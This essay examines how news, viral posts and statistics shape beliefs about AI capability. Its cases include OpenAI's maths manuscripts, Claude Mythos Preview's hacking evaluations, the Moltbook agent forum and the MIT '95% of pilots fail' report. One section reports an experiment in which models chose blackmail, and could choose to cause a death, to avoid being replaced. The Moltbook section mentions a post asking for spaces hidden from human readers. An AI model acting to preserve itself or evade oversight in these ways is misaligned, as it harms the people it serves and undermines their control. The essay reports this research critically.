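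By then, anyone who had concluded from the October 2025 episode that AI only looks up old mathematics was mistaken, although the belief had started from a sound correction. Nobody seems to have measured how many people still believe this, and the nearest evidence is anecdotal. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that mathematicians who had tried only earlier models did not yet appreciate how useful the newer ones were. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* quotes Bloom on a related mistake. Some mathematicians had seen AI solve a few simple Erdős problems and "wrongly generalised" that all of them were simple. They were underrating the problems, not the models, but they too had drawn a general conclusion from a few early cases.

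### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI's October 6, 2026 release of 722 manuscripts, which contain the results on 372 problems mentioned earlier, came with many more qualifications than Weil's post. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many, but not all, of the proofs have versions that the proof checker Lean can verify, and that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. It also mentions statistics on how many problems the model attempted, but readers have to open the repository to find the number, about 4,000. Constantin (2026) reported that number in *OpenAI maths release*, written for The Next Web, along with OpenAI's warning that some results without a formal version could have issues.

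Readers' impressions of the release depend on which numbers they have seen. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Including partial progress raises the rate to 9%, far below the 45% that the paper cites from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A reader who remembers only the figure 722 may think the system solves every problem it is given.

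However, a single new theorem refutes the belief that AI cannot do new mathematics, even if the success rate is low. One of the Lean-checked papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing part of that region.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The October 2025 correction had removed the entire claim, while the one a year later removed 0.4% of the manuscripts. A short headline saying that OpenAI had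 retracted mathematical results would have been accurate both times, and the second would have seemed familiar to a reader who already believed that these announcements turn out to be wrong. Retraction Watch made the scale clear by putting both numbers in its headline.

Developers leave some qualifications to their results unpublished. A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked AI laboratories to publish such details. The group had received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), ask for the prompts, time taken and estimated cost of each result, and for the number of comparable problems the model tried and failed to solve. They also urge laboratories not to use mathematical results as marketing. OpenAI consulted the group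 and published the number of attempts, but according to Leech and colleagues it gave the prompts for only ten proofs. In May, a Google DeepMind team had included the total number of problems in its claim, announcing, as quoted in Quanta, that an AI agent had solved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems".

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of April 7, 2026 was harder to check, because few outsiders could use the model. The company said Claude Mythos Preview was too capable at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. The programme, Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic claimed "a leap" in the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them.

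Some later coverage repeated the claim as fact, while some leaned towards doubt. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens by stating that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This may well be true, but nothing in the sentence prompts readers to ask who tested it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes continued improvement on isolated hacking puzzles and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. Tom Quinn, covering the same tests for the technology site Digit, wrote that the jury was still out, under a summary saying that the model struggles more with complex attack chains. Both accounts can be right, because AISI was describing how much the model had improved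 on earlier ones, while Digit was describing how well it performed, and a model may still be weakest at the tasks on which it has improved most.

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and treated the two skills separately. For exploiting known flaws, it combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about three months ahead. In one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

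Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI attributes this to the comparisons the sceptics used. Some testers had measured an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing members received in April. Several of the tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum, which hides any difference between them.

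No public test of finding software flaws was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations recorded. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But spending on the search had also jumped, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The startup AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

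The most informative case was curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. Glasswing members were more enthusiastic. Mozilla rated it as good as elite security researchers, but noted that it had found no new types of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, and that its improvement in finding them probably lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Those improvements still help maintainers, who have to read the reports.

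### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell openly is also claiming that the product is extremely powerful. The warning attracts more coverage than an ordinary launch would, and the resulting limits on access keep most sceptics from testing the claim. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quotes one such sceptic, who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model or tell what role humans had played, and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, correctly responds that AI need not match human intelligence in general to cause harm, but this does not answer the complaint about access.

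In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel gave the name "criti-hype" to a related problem, criticism that accepts the seller's account of what a technology can do but presents it as a threat instead of a promise. Critics of social media, for example, sometimes took the platforms' word for how precisely they could steer people's behaviour. Such criticism spreads the seller's claims to people who distrust advertising, and it draws attention away from the product's real but duller faults. By this standard, an alarmed article about Mythos Preview is criti-hype if it rests only on Anthropic's announcement, even if its author dislikes Anthropic, but not if it rests on AISI's tests.

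The argument gives people a reason to check a warning, but they can't use it to predict what they will find. Anthropic had the same commercial interest in both halves of its claim, and Epoch AI found strong evidence for one and ambiguous evidence for the other. Anthropic also lost sales, at least for a time, by holding the model back. That is only weak evidence against a pure publicity motive, because the free credits put the model in front of large potential customers. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responded to the charge that his explainer video, made days after the announcement, had been too alarmist. He put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50".

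Testers could get better evidence about the capability by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same unfamiliar code and the same budget, then counting the flaws that human experts confirm. If the older model found nearly as many, Anthropic's claim of a leap in finding flaws would be wrong, whatever the company's motives. The testers would need access to the version that customers receive and the freedom to publish a disappointing result.

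Motives are harder to test, though a company's conduct over several launches gives some indication. A developer that warned only for effect would have little reason to play down its next model. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it wrote in the model's documentation that the model scored "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on tests such as exploit development. Researchers could test whether warnings work as advertising, whatever the developer intended, by showing some buyers a warning and others an ordinary launch page with the same test scores, then asking both groups how capable they think the model is and what they would pay for it.

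The lack of a wave of catastrophic attacks after GPT-5.5's public release does not settle whether the alarm over Mythos Preview was exaggerated, though some sceptics argued that it did. GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. And if Glasswing members repaired their software in time, one would expect a summer without such attacks even if the warning was true.

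## How news coverage and viral posts change a claim

Few people read a launch page such as Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview. They see an article, a screenshot or a video about it instead. A reporter chooses which announcements to cover and whom to call about them. An editor writes a headline of perhaps a dozen words, with no room for the conditions of a test. Readers share what surprises them, and platforms such as YouTube and X tend to show a post to more people when the first viewers click, watch or reply. A qualification can be lost at any of these steps without anyone intending to mislead.

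### What reporters pick up and whom they quote

Reporters write mostly about products their readers know. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* draws on 12,000 articles that 500 major outlets in 37 markets published in 2025. ChatGPT appeared in 36% of the coverage, DeepSeek in 19% and Google's Gemini in 11%. OpenAI accounted for 22% of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic for 4%.

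Carma, which sells media analysis, measured attention rather than accuracy, but its figures suggest that many readers know AI largely through ChatGPT. David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, told the BBC that when the media talk about AI they "think of it as a single entity", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Treating AI this way makes it easy to mistake a ChatGPT failure for a limit of AI in general, or to assume that ChatGPT can do whatever a specialised system has just done.

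People who work for technology companies also do much of the explaining in news coverage of AI. Tech Policy Press describes a study by the New Protagonist Network, which examined whom the New York Times mentioned and quoted in a sample of AI articles from January to March 2024. The network concluded that people in the commercial technology industry had a disproportionate influence on the paper's reporting.

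Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found the same pattern before ChatGPT was released. Nearly 60% of articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of articles. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem at hand.

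Quoting insiders is reasonable when only they have used a model, and none of these studies shows that the articles were wrong. But if the insiders leave out a qualification, nobody else in the article can supply it. Reporters repeat sceptical claims just as readily, such as the widely cited figure that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail.

### How tone differs between regions and channels

News coverage that relies heavily on industry sources is not always positive. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models wrote down the moral of each article, reduced it to a few keywords and rated the article's sentiment. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, greed, bias and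 exploitation, while those of articles from the other regions were more often about progress, prosperity and cooperation.

North American news was more negative than news elsewhere in general, not only about AI, and it was less negative about AI than about other subjects. To test whether North American journalists were especially worried about AI, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles that had turned up in the same searches but were mainly about other subjects. A North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. For articles on other subjects, the chance was 41% in North America and 15% to 25% elsewhere.

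North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, and this gap shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment. That adjustment is weaker evidence than the comparison articles because they used the same models to rate both the moral and the sentiment from the same text. An article with a cautionary moral will usually seem negative, so the adjustment may remove part of the difference it is supposed to explain. Coverage in the more positive regions is not a neutral baseline either. Biały and colleagues cite an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media in which national pride and optimism were constant themes and risks were almost absent.

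Differences between channels can be as large as those between regions. For *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21,773 English-language items about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024. They classified most of the content with a language model and other software, and checked samples by hand.

| Channel | Items | Median length in words | Focuses on a particular case | Gives wider context | Explains how models generate text |
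|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 898 | 74.9% | 31.5% | under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | 63.5% | 12.7% | under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 42.9% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 61.9% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 49.8% | 6.2% | 1.1% |

News had the least positive tone, roughly neutral on average, while YouTube and TikTok had the most positive. The overall tone became more positive over the two years. Speakers on YouTube and TikTok also used more words that express certainty. In one example, a speaker described the chatbots as doctors you can always trust.

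Most news articles (79%), YouTube videos (76%) and research press releases (57%) mentioned problems with the quality of information, such as invented citations. TikTok videos and Reddit posts mentioned risks less often. They discussed using chatbots for therapy the most (27% and 31%), but only 3% and 6% mentioned risks to human care and support.

Length explains some of this, since a 228-word clip has less room for caveats than a half-hour lecture. But it can't explain why news articles mentioned information problems slightly more often than YouTube videos more than three times as long. The difference in the last column of the table may matter most for beliefs about capability: outside YouTube, almost nobody explained that a language model composes its answers. This fits the poll described earlier, in which 45% of US adults thought chatbots look answers up in a database, although neither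 study shows that the coverage caused the belief.

### Moltbook

In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post and humans could watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. The owner gives the agent a simple personality and tells it to join Moltbook. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and calling for the end of the human age.

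Prominent technologists brought the site a wider audience. Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy said it was the most incredible thing he had seen recently that came close to a science-fiction takeoff. He also shared screenshots of a post asking for private spaces where humans could not read what bots wrote to each other. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review later traced this post to a human pretending to be a bot. Karpathy went on to call the site a "dumpster fire".

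People who read only a headline can miss important caveats in the article. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), a careful Associated Press article, mentions in its opening paragraph that some people appeared to be hijacking the site to role-play as AI. Further down, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School explains that the agents' models were trained on Reddit posts and science fiction, so a model told to post on such a site will produce something like a Reddit comment full of AI clichés. Fortune ran the article under a headline in which "agents start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans", with no mention of the role-playing or Mollick's explanation.

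Moltbook's own numbers were also misleading. By February 5 the site listed more than 1.6 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz, who had found the site's database unprotected, counted only about 17,000 human owners. Gal Nagli, one of the researchers, said he had told his agent to register a million accounts. If the site's total included those accounts, they made up most of it. Nagli also found that anyone with some technical skill could post as any agent.

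Far fewer agents took part than had registered. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found posts or comments from 55,932 accounts in the first two weeks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) later found about 185,000 active agents in a much larger collection of over 4 million posts.

### How much of Moltbook was human-directed

The strongest evidence of human involvement concerns individual posts. Besides the post Karpathy shared, Li cites findings by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Stewart found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

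Li also tried to measure how much people were directing agents across the whole site, using the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, which are at least four hours on Moltbook, then look at the site and decide whether to post. If a person tells an agent to post right away, that post breaks the rhythm. For each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so perfectly regular posting scores 0. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and accounts above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%), and left the remaining 29.9% undecided.

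These percentages are rough because the score can misclassify accounts. An agent that checks in every four hours and posts with probability q each time, with nobody prompting it, scores √(1 − q). If it posts at half of its check-ins, it scores 0.71 and counts as undecided. A security breach also took the site offline for about 44 hours. If that gap counted as one of its intervals, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would score around 1 or higher. A spammer's script can also post on a perfect schedule and be classified as autonomous. The accounts classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, nearly twice the six check-ins a four-hour cycle allows, so many of them probably ran on some other timer.

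Li had no accounts known to be human-run or autonomous to test the method on, and relied on the shutdown instead. When the site reopened, owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that people were running the irregular accounts. But the regular agents also needed a person to log them in, and the interpretation conflicts with another part of the paper, where Li attributes a burst of regular posting after the restart to those agents returning before the humans did.

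Li's best-known finding is that none of six viral themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, started with a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify only four of the six first posters from timing data. Only 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous, so four chosen at random would include no autonomous account about half the time. One theme, agents writing about "my human", came from the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, which could mean that people had been prompting them or that posters had tired of the joke.

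That 0.43% also shows how unrepresentative the alarming screenshots were. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (*Agents in the Wild*, 2026) counted 21 friendly expressions towards humans for each hostile one during nine days on the site. They also found that adversarial posts, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, drew six times as much engagement as normal content. Someone looking for posts to screenshot would probably have found the strangest ones first.

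Some sceptics overstated the opposite case. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 declared that "Everything about Moltbook is hype." Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's description of the site as "more puppetry than autonomy" and a developer's statement that nothing happens there without explicit human direction. People did create the accounts and write the instructions, but they didn't necessarily choose each post, since OpenClaw's design lets an agent read the site and reply while its owner is asleep. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) is more cautious, warning that some of the content may have come from humans or simple bots.

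Large numbers of language-model agents posted on Moltbook and responded to each other's posts, but they hardly conversed. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms, and 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered. The site also had security failures, including leaked access keys and login tokens. Moltbook showed that agents could keep posting without supervision, but not that they had formed plans of their own. Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode changed what the public thinks AI can do.

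### From "blackmail" to "murder"

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on how AI models behave when someone is about to replace them. In the main scenario, a model learned that a fictional company executive was having an affair, and it could threaten to reveal this to avoid going offline. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme scenario, models could kill the executive by cancelling a life-saving emergency alert. Anthropic described this scenario as "extremely contrived" and even less likely than the blackmail one.

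Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about the experiment. The video attracted few viewers at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", and it reached 10 million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that Spartz told this story at an event for video creators, some of whom receive funding from AI safety groups.

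Spartz found the detail deep in Anthropic's paper, but "murder" in a title suggests that an AI system tried to kill a real person. The experiment tested what models do when researchers arrange a conflict and leave few ways out. The results are useful, but they are little evidence of how often such conflicts arise. The old title, which used "blackmail", also didn't make clear that the executive was fictional, and the new one added a second distortion by putting the less realistic scenario first. A viewer who later learned about the set-up might dismiss the experiment as a stunt, which would also be a mistake, because models from five companies chose blackmail in most runs.

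Both the figure of 10 million views and the explanation for it come from Spartz. YouTube might have begun recommending the video for other reasons, and a fair test would have shown each title to a random group of viewers during the same week. Creators still act on what they think worked. Spartz has since moved from covering industry news towards stories about AI takeovers because, he said, storytelling evokes "the most primal caveman emotion".

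### Does human-sounding language mislead readers?

Critics of AI coverage often argue that anthropomorphic language, which describes software in human terms such as "thinks", "decides" and "hallucinates", leads people to overestimate what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study of 815 people in the United States between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of published articles.

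Of these participants, 718 read neutral explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch. The researchers prepared two versions of each set with the same substance. One version, for example, said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The questions covered responsibility for harms, loss of human control, replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

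The wording made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures when both technologies were combined. It was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI will equal human teachers within 10 to 20 years. For language models alone, weak evidence suggested that wording affected answers about teachers, but one weak result among so many comparisons could easily be chance.

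Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including a passage suggesting that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). The second result is less reliable because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, and everyone received them in the same order. There was no comparison group for this text either.

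The results for the dangers text were inconclusive on loss of human control, and the combined answers about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other experts favoured no change by a factor of 7. So the articles made people think worse of AI without clearly changing what they expected it to be able to do.

The experiment weakens the common criticism that anthropomorphic wording misleads readers, at least when they read a single article. Two other findings also weaken it. Zhou and colleagues found that all five channels mostly described language models in non-human terms, though TikTok and Reddit had some striking exceptions. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, an analysis of 1,631 news articles, concludes that human-like wording serves several purposes and does not always fuel hype.

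The wording could still have a slower effect. Participants had presumably been reading for years that AI "thinks", and a few pages of neutral prose were unlikely to undo that. Hou and colleagues also did not ask whether readers understood how a language model works, and a word like "hallucination" might do the most damage to that understanding. Researchers could test for a slower effect by giving people differently worded AI news for several months and then asking them to predict which tasks a system will get right.

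The result is no excuse for retitling the video. Spartz's two titles were equally anthropomorphic, since blackmail and murder are both human crimes, but they described different events. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the neutral articles differed only in wording and had little effect, while the articles that shifted opinion made different claims.

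## How one weak statistic became common knowledge

In August 2025, business journalists began reporting that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code, and a pilot is a small trial before full use. The figure came from a 26-page report by a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and people soon began citing it regularly as evidence that AI is overhyped. Articles differed on what the 95% was a percentage of, and much of that confusion was already in the report.

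### What the researchers collected

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The research ran from January to June 2025. The report's cover carries the name of MIT NANDA, a project that builds infrastructure for AI agents.

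Only one chart in the report has data resembling the famous number. The chart shows that 80% of organisations had investigated general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had successfully implemented one. For task-specific tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job such as reviewing contracts, the figures were 60%, 20% and 5%.

These percentages come from what individuals told the interviewers, without supporting company accounts, and Challapally and colleagues call them only "directionally accurate". Sanders, a business author, points out that Challapally and colleagues give no details about the interviewees' seniority or access to financial records. They don't state the chart's sample size either. If it was the 52 organisations, 5% means two or three companies. With three successes in a random sample of 52, the usual margin of error would allow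 a true rate from about 2% to 16%. But the sample may not be representative, as Challapally and colleagues concede that organisations willing to discuss their AI problems may differ from the rest.

### Five meanings of 5%

The report gives the 5% or the 95% in several forms, which do not mean the same thing.

| Statement in the report | What it counts | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of organisations get "zero return" | Organisations | Any return |
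| 5% of "integrated AI pilots" extract millions in value | Pilots | Millions of dollars |
| 5% of custom tools reach production | Tools | Regular use after the pilot |
| 5% of organisations successfully implemented a task-specific tool | Organisations | A "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit or both |
| 5% of enterprises have AI tools in their workflows at scale | Firms with annual revenue above $100 million | Use at scale |

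A pilot that saves a company $200,000 a year has a measurable return, which disproves "zero return" by the first standard, but it fails by the second because it does not extract millions. In an appendix, the researchers add another definition, deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable results. They measured returns six months after the pilot and warn that six months may be too short for complex systems and could understate success.

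The fourth row gives the chart's own definition, which depends on users or executives having remarked on the effect. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, read the report several times that August and could not find where the claim of zero return came from. He noted in a LinkedIn post, *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (Werbach, 2025), that a tool counted as "unsuccessful" under this definition may still have produced some return.

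The claim that 95% of organisations had no return can be true only if nearly all those that successfully implemented chatbots gained nothing from them. Challapally and colleagues write that chatbots mainly improve individual productivity, not profit, but they accepted a productivity gain as success for task-specific tools. They also found that workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, and that this unofficial use often gave a better return than the companies' own projects. Fortune covered that finding on August 19 as a booming "shadow AI economy", but it never became as well known as the 95% figure.

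### Five in 100 or five in 20

Suppose the chart describes 100 companies. Sixty investigate a task-specific tool, 20 run a pilot and five implement a tool successfully. The headline counts the other 95 as failed pilots, although 80 of them never ran one. Of the 20 that did, five (25%) succeeded. Industry analyst R. Scott Raynovich made this objection in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, within weeks of the report's release, and Wiblin built a video around the objection in April 2026.

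The report's text supports this reading of the chart. Its summary describes the 60%, 20% and 5% as shares of organisations. For chatbots, Challapally and colleagues calculated a rate of about 83% from pilot to implementation, close to the 80% that the chart's rounded figures imply. The same calculation for task-specific tools gives 25%, but they did not print that figure and instead wrote of a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

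However, 25% is not the success rate of pilots either, because the chart counts companies, and one company can run several pilots. If each of the 20 companies ran five pilots, and five companies had one success each, then five pilots in 100 succeeded and the headline was right. If each company ran one pilot, the rate was 25%. The report's appendix lists interview questions about how many pilots each organisation had launched since January 2024, how many of those now ran at scale, and whether the organisation had seen a measurable return on any generative AI project. Challapally and colleagues did not publish the answers, which would have directly tested the two most quoted versions of the claim.

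The 25% figure is even less precise than the 5%, because it is based on only about ten organisations, a fifth of the 52. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

Another passage seems to contradict both figures. Tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools that companies built themselves about 33%, so the overall rate would be at least 33%. Some of the difference may be because deployment is an easier standard than a marked and sustained effect. But a table on the same page labels nearly identical numbers, 66% and 33%, as shares of deployments. These add up to almost 100%, so they may not be success rates.

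### How the figure spread

The claim reached a wide audience through *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), published in a Fortune newsletter for finance executives on August 18, 2025. Its headline stated that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Estrada did not invent the error, since the headline was close to a sentence in the report it covered.

The article did introduce new errors. It gave the sample as 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, more than twice the real numbers. Estrada had interviewed Challapally, and it is unclear where the larger numbers came from. The article also described the successful 5% as achieving "rapid revenue acceleration", a standard that does not appear in the report. It said companies' own tools succeeded "one-third as often" as purchased ones, but the report's figures were 33% and 67%, or about half as often.

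The statistic was hard for other people to check because the report was hard to get. Werbach looked for it on NANDA's website and found a form asking for his details. He filled it in, received nothing, and eventually found a copy attached to someone else's LinkedIn post. According to Wiblin, the form also asked people how they planned to use the "agentic web", the network of AI agents that NANDA promotes.

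Over the following days, the claim changed from a statement about pilots to one about whole companies, and then to one about money:

- On August 19, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) reported that 95% of organisations were seeing no business return.
- On August 21, a Fortune article about the software company Palantir repeated the version about failing pilots as background. Lichtenberg (2025), in *How AI darling Palantir became the S&P 500’s best and worst stock*, discloses that generative AI helped with the first draft.
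- On August 22, a sponsored article, Daily Herald's *Nvidia Drops 3.5%* (2025), told readers that only 5% of AI pilots "actually generate revenue".
- On August 25, the headline of Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) applied the figure to investments.

THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025) reported the sample correctly on August 28. But Kahn (2025) had already repeated Fortune's inflated numbers in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, an article that was otherwise more thoughtful than most.

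The explanation for the failures also changed, which matters more for beliefs about what AI can do. Challapally and colleagues blamed a "learning gap", meaning mainly that AI tools do not retain feedback, adapt to their surroundings or improve with use. That is a claim about the capability of tools in early 2025. Kahn described the learning gap as people and organisations not understanding how to use the tools, so that "the problem was not the tech". The report partly supports his reading, since Challapally and colleagues deny in it that model quality explains the divide. But when they asked users and executives about barriers, concern about the quality of model output ranked second, after unwillingness to adopt new tools.

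Most people called it "the MIT study", which made an informal report sound like reviewed research. The university's name had recently lent credibility to a claim in favour of AI too. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a widely discussed paper on AI and scientific productivity, The Decoder reported. Nobody has shown that NANDA's data were unreliable in that way, but readers of its report cannot see how the data lead to the conclusion.

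### Did the report move the stock market?

On August 19, the Nasdaq composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 1.5%. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 3.5% and Palantir 9.4%. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, wrote the next morning that the report appeared to have helped cause the sell-off. Wiblin is careful about the 95% figure but accepts this claim, calling the figure a myth that "moved global markets".

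The timing does not fit this explanation well. Estrada's article came out before trading opened on Monday, but the sharp fall came on Tuesday. AI shares were already under some pressure on Monday, which Barchart's *Citron Research Just Warned AGAIN on Palantir* (2025) attributed to a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the AI market was probably in a bubble. Citron Research, a short seller (a firm that profits when a share price falls), had separately published an attack on Palantir's valuation. According to Lichtenberg, Palantir fell for six trading sessions in a row, so its slide began the week before Estrada's article.

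News can take a day to spread, so the delay does not rule out the study as a cause of Tuesday's fall. But Choe's Associated Press account of that day's trading does not mention the study. Choe cites complaints that share prices had risen too far since April, and a build-up of bets against Palantir. On Wednesday, a strategist at the bank UBS named the study as one possible contributor, according to Marshall Independent's *Wall Street steadies* (2025), which adds that high prices may have been the larger factor. UBS's own note, *What tech pressure says about the AI trade*, states only that "some of the fall was attributed" to the study, without naming anyone who made the connection.

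Il Sole 24 Ore also listed the report as a contributor, alongside a possible move by investors into companies that benefit from lower interest rates. UBS noted that nearly 70% of the companies in the S&P 500, a broader index, rose that day. That is consistent with such a move, but also with a loss of confidence in AI companies for any reason.

Stock indexes can fall this much without a study to blame. On August 18, 2026, the Nasdaq fell 1.3% and the S&P 500 fell 0.7%, compared with 1.5% and 0.6% on the day of the 2025 fall. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 8/18/2026* (2026) mentions only criticism that AI shares had become too expensive. The 2025 fall did not turn into a crash, and the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, ended that August down 0.16%, according to Fortune.

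A proper test would examine prices minute by minute as the story spread, and check whether shares in companies that sell AI tools to businesses fell more than shares in similar companies that do not. Even that might not isolate the report's effect, because Altman's remarks and Citron's attack came in the same few days. Kahn thought investors were looking for reasons to sell. The report may have given some of them a reason, but there is no good evidence that it did more.

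### Interests on both sides

The best-known statistic in the case against AI came from Challapally and colleagues, who build AI themselves. They conclude that companies need agents that remember and learn, and they name NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture) among the frameworks that will support such agents. They advise companies to buy these systems instead of building their own, and warn that supplier relationships will become hard to change in about 18 months.

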